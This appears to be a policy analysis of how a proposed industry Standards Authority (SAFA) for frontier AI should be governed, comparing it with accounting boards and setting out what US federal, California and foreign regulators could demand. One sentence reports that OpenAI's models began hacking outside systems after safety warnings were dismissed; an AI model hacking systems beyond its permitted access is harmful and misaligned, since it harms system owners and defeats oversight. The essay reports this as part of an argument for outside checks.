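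The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that the White House published on 3 December for carrying out the Accord. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will introduce its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee by then. The companies will therefore hire auditors before anyone has agreed on what the auditors should check.

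SAFA does not appear to have launched. In September, OpenAI described it as work in progress, and the December dates apply only to the Accord. No charter or list of directors seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell who governs it. A secondhand report of a launch is weak evidence until one of the companies publishes those documents.

### Who should write the rules

The Council on Foreign Relations article, which responds to Hassabis's proposal, calls for safety specifications to be funded only with non-industry money. It compares companies that pay their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes separating three jobs (writing the specifications, maintaining the testing tools and evaluating the models) and giving each its own finances.

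A foundation or a modest public grant might cover the cost of writing specifications without industry money. Hassabis expected the Authority's main costs to be technical staff and the computing power for large-scale tests, and writing a specification needs good people but far less computing power. Separation would work less well if the specification writers depended on the companies for access to models. The article warns that companies now grant outsiders such access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

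Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wants to model AI oversight on accounting. An independent private board would write requirements for frontier developers, and auditors would check whether each developer had met them. He argues that after *Trump v. Slaughter*, almost any federal AI regulator would answer to the president, so a private board would be more independent than an agency. He also thinks the companies have already done much of the work. For instance, Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019.

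Gadinis is sceptical about relying on a board's structure. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to check the chief executive, and he thinks it failed as soon as it tried. In his view, a procedure that outsiders inspect does bind companies. This is a fair warning against relying on public seats alone, and a regulator should ask for published audits as well.

The Canadian developer Cohere has reportedly called the plan a cartel. 李 describes a related worry, that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and exclude open-source developers from writing the standards. These concerns are less serious if the standards are optional and customers ignore them, because a small developer then loses little by staying outside. But if the government will accept only models that SAFA's auditors have passed, three companies will have a say in whether their competitors can sell. Government recognition of SAFA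 would therefore give a regulator leverage over it, but would also make the cartel charge more serious.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants binding rules, and according to Gadinis he would pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, wants an office with the power to block a release. Gadinis's objection that the president could dismiss the officials in charge would apply to both proposals. But a statute would remain in force under a president who disliked it, whereas companies can leave a voluntary body whenever a standard becomes inconvenient.

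The administration now favours self-policing, but its approach has shifted over the year. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the White House said that overseeing all new models would be government overreach and would chill free speech and innovation. The same month it restricted access to Anthropic's best models, and officials later drafted the order for a self-regulatory body. Self-policing can move quickly, and a government that changes its approach every few weeks might well do worse. But on the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the Accord's internal teams will need someone outside the company to complain to.

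### How well the accounting comparison holds

Gadinis is right that accounting shows a private board can write rules that much of the world accepts. But the SEC decided which accounts foreign companies could file in the US, so it could press the international accounting board to become independent, and no official has comparable power over SAFA.

| | The FASB in 1996 | SAFA in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
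| Federal duty on the firms | Public companies had to file audited accounts | None to have a model's safety audited |
| Fallback power | The SEC could set the standards itself | No federal agency has a general power to set them |
| Official recognition | SEC policy since 1973 | None |
| Main funders | Audit firms, many companies and buyers of publications | Three direct competitors |
| State of measurement | Established methods, with disputes over hard cases | No settled way to measure the risks |

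Several federal bodies have part of the power the SEC had. The Commerce Department can test models if developers agree. Export controls can cut off access to a model, as happened to Anthropic in June, but they don't give anyone the job of writing safety standards. Congress could pass a law creating the missing power.

The SEC itself may come closest. It decides what public companies must tell investors, and Basu notes that Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for a share sale. Google's parent company is already listed. The SEC could propose that listed AI developers disclose whether they follow a recognised safety standard and, if not, why not. That would give them a reason to follow a standard without requiring them to. But the SEC would have to show that investors need the information, and its opponents would go to court, as they did over its 2024 rule on climate disclosures. The rule also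 wouldn't cover OpenAI for now, because OpenAI has delayed its share sale.

Another problem with the comparison is that AI lacks agreed measurements. An auditor can check a company's cash balance against a bank statement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, AI benchmarks quickly become too easy, evaluators don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when a model changes. Public members would therefore be voting on standards whose technical basis is still in dispute. That increases the need for expertise, but also for outsiders, because someone has to decide how much uncertainty the public should accept.

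Customers could do some of the SEC's work. A bank might refuse to buy a model without a SAFA audit, and an injured person's lawyer might ask why a developer ignored the standard. This pressure could make SAFA's standards important, but it wouldn't give any one customer much influence over the board.

### Analysis: what a US federal agency could do

No US agency appears to have asked for public members on SAFA's board, so this application is hypothetical. The Commerce Department is a reasonable choice to make the request because CAISI is part of it. But the department has no fallback power, and the president has shown little interest in new regulation.

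#### What SAFA needs

The companies behind SAFA want predictability. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the government's interventions last summer as excessive, and Hassabis told Axios that the action against Anthropic had been "a bit of a wake-up call". If federal officials accepted SAFA's tests as good evidence that a model was ready for release, members would have less reason to fear another sudden order.

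SAFA would also benefit from a role under the Accord. If officials said that an auditor with SAFA's qualification met the Accord's requirement for an external auditor, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would have a reason to use SAFA's standards.

Hassabis wanted the body to work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on threats to national security. A private group can't easily judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon unless officials share classified information.

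#### Which threats are believable

A threat of federal rules would not work well here because the industry has good reason to think such rules are unlikely, at least until Congress acts. The threat also has a weakness that was absent in 1996. The heads of all three companies have publicly asked for some form of regulation, so federal rules might do them little harm or even help them against smaller rivals. Meta and Nvidia would probably dislike such rules more, but they are not designing SAFA.

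The agency would do better to offer recognition and make clear that it will withhold it from a board without public members. The bargaining model needs a small change for this. Let B be the value of recognition to the companies, r the chance that they get it with public members, and s the chance that they get it without them. They should accept public members if the cost C satisfies

C < (r − s) × B

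Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognition is worth $200 million because it speeds up releases. If the companies see a 30% chance of recognition with public members and a 10% chance without them, they will give up at most $40 million. If they expect the White House to recognise SAFA whoever sits on its board, r and s are equal and they will give up nothing. The agency therefore has to start inside the government, by getting Clayton's task force to agree that recognition will depend on who governs the body.

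The agency can also point to alternatives to the Standards Authority. The Accord's signatories could develop standards at their own meetings. OpenAI has also backed the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outsiders can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The agency could rely on that work instead, much as the SEC once threatened to encourage a competitor to the international accounting board. The threat would be more believable once Appia had published something an auditor could use.

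#### Which seats and rights to ask for

Hassabis's proposal for an independent majority is a good opening demand, since the companies would have to explain abandoning it. But the agency should define "independent". Many leading AI researchers have worked for the large developers or own shares in them. One reported candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. He may be an excellent adviser, but he would not qualify as a public member under any reasonable test.

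Suppose the board has 12 seats. The agency could ask for seven public members, one member from each of the three founding companies, and two from other developers, including one that releases open models. Appointments and changes to the by-laws would need eight votes. The public members would need at least one industry member's support, so the five industry members could block such a decision if they all agreed.

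If the companies refuse a public majority, the agency should insist on at least five public seats. Five members can still block a decision that needs eight of 12 votes, but four cannot. The by-laws should require eight votes no matter how many members are present.

Some of the public seats should go to people who would suffer if a model went wrong, such as those who run hospital computer systems or represent small banks' customers. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. SAFA probably can't write standards on all of these, but public members could at least ask why it left one out.

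The agency should ask for a public majority on any SAFA committee that will define frontier models, write the incident rules or set auditor qualifications, even if it accepts a public minority on the main board. The definition determines which companies have to be tested, the incident rules determine what the public learns after a failure, and the qualifications determine who can report unfavorable findings to a large client.

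#### What a lawful letter could say

The Commerce Department could publish the same letter to every body that wants its recognition. The central passage might read:

> The Department is considering whether to rely on qualifications that private bodies set for auditors of frontier AI models. It proposes to rely only on bodies whose boards have a majority of members independent of AI developers. It invites comments on this proposal and has not decided whether to adopt it.

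The letter should not mention export controls, federal contracts, a company's past security failures or SAFA's views on whether AI development should slow down. The last subject is politically sensitive because Amodei is the industry's best-known advocate of a slowdown, and Basu describes him as a villain to Trump's supporters. If officials complained about his opinions while demanding new directors, a court could reasonably suspect that they wanted to change what SAFA publishes.

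A competition lawyer should advise separately on Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown. In his proposal, a federal agency would have overseen the body, but no such agency would oversee SAFA. The department should not ask SAFA to coordinate a slowdown unless Congress has authorised it.

#### How the companies might respond

The Accord already requires outside auditors and independent board committees, and pointing to these would be the companies' easiest reply. But each committee belongs to one company's board and owes its duties to that company, so it can't represent people outside the company when six competitors agree on a common standard.

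They might also accept the principle and then fill the public seats with friendly experts. The definition of independence and a right to six weeks' notice of appointments would help prevent this. Some choices could still be awkward. Rice, for example, was reportedly on SAFA's shortlist for chair and is also an external participant in Clayton's task force. If she became chair, she should leave the task force before it advised on recognising SAFA. Federal officials' seats on CHAI's board drew a similar complaint.

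A more serious risk is an appeal to the president. Technology leaders reportedly got the June executive order narrowed by calling him, and the White House has asked for an industry consensus before it takes part. Zuckerberg and Huang could therefore delay recognition by disagreeing. The department should say how many developers must support a standard, because leaving consensus undefined gives every large company a veto.

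The three founders may not stay united. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, so a public majority should bother Anthropic less than most companies. If one founder openly accepted a public majority, the other two would have to explain their refusal to customers and employees. PwC's promise to keep funding the Public Oversight Board put similar pressure on the other audit firms in 2000.

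#### Fixing the change in place

Because SAFA has no by-laws yet, it can include the public seats from the first day and let public members veto any change to those seats. The founders should also pay several years' contributions in advance.

The task force's report gives the department an early deadline. If the report recommends recognising private standards, it can also list the conditions for recognition. Congress could later put those conditions into law, and the Accord's signatories have already accepted that this might make sense. Meanwhile, the auditors the companies hire this month could agree in their contracts to adopt a recognised standard once there is one. Otherwise each company may get used to a private method and resist changing it.

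A monitoring board would protect the arrangement better than a single federal official could. Gadinis admires the monitoring board used in international accounting, although he describes its power as a veto over the standard-setting board, not over the trustees who choose that board. SAFA could copy the extra layer of trustees, which makes it harder for a president to place an ally on the technical board. But the extra layer would add cost and delay to a body that has to update its tests every few months.

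### Analysis: what California could do

California has more legal power over developers than the Commerce Department does, but its officials would face federal opposition. SAFA needs the state to choose its standards, because its members will want them to count among the "industry-consensus best practices" in the state's law. Gadinis wrote in September that California had just registered inspectors but that they still had no written standard to inspect against. If so, the state needs the kind of standard that SAFA plans to produce.

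The legislature could credibly threaten to pass another law, one that lets a developer cite a private standard only if people independent of developers hold a majority on the board that wrote it. The state has passed AI laws before, so the companies would take a bill seriously, but they would also expect the federal government to fight it. *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws* (Edwards, 2026) describes an order that created a federal task force to sue over state AI laws and told the commerce secretary to withhold broadband money from states whose laws conflict with national policy.

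California should therefore start with a smaller demand. It could require any developer that relies on a private standard to disclose who paid for the standard, who sits on the standard setter's board and how the board members voted. This would be a small burden on the companies and would give newspapers and competitors information to examine. If the disclosures showed that three funders made all the decisions, it would be easier to argue for requiring public members.

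In a letter, California should offer every standard setter the same terms and cite only powers the state already has. Officials could write that they are deciding which standards to recommend to inspectors and intend to consider each body's independence. A recommendation might survive a federal challenge longer than a new law would, because a court would have less to strike down. But a later governor could drop it without anyone's approval, so the state should seek a statute once the federal position is clearer.

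The companies would probably respond by asking Congress to override the state. They might still prefer to settle, since they have to comply with California's rules while Congress debates. The state should ask SAFA to put the public seats in its by-laws, so that a federal law overriding state rules would not automatically remove them.

### Analysis: what a foreign regulator could do

The European Commission has the strongest position of any foreign regulator because it can already set binding requirements for general-purpose AI. SAFA's members want to test a model once and use the results everywhere, but if the Commission rejects SAFA's tests, they will have to produce separate evidence for Europe. The SEC's reconciliation requirement once put foreign companies in a similar situation.

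The Commission should use this to ask for representation from outside the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American companies. Two or three public members from other countries would not solve the problem, but they could object when a standard assumed US law or tested a model only in English. The Commission should ask to be consulted on these appointments but leave the final choice to SAFA, because Washington would certainly object if a foreign government controlled the board of an American organisation.

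The Commission could quote promises that some of the companies have made. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Cohere also signed, but Google and Meta did not. Signatories agreed to allow some independent testing and to develop common technical standards. The Commission could ask SAFA to show that its standards meet those promises, though it couldn't enforce them against Google, which didn't sign.

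The companies might respond by creating a European branch with public members and leaving the American board unchanged. That would be a partial success if the branch could vote on the standards. If it could only comment on how Europe applied them, the Commission should keep its own tests.

Britain has much less bargaining power, since its AI Security Institute can't compel anyone to submit a model. But Britain can bring people together. The National reports that the government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing regulators, and that Prime Minister Andy Burnham will set out his ideas later in December. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended King Charles's launch of a set of AI principles, which say that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles' backers did not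 design them to shape regulation, so they give Britain little to enforce.

A coalition of the Commission, Britain and several other governments could still offer to accept the same tests, which no member could do alone. This would save the companies a great deal of duplicate work. In return, the governments could ask SAFA for a monitoring board with a say over the public seats. Each government would have to accept members it had not chosen, and the group would need to agree on its conditions before SAFA's founders finish writing the by-laws.
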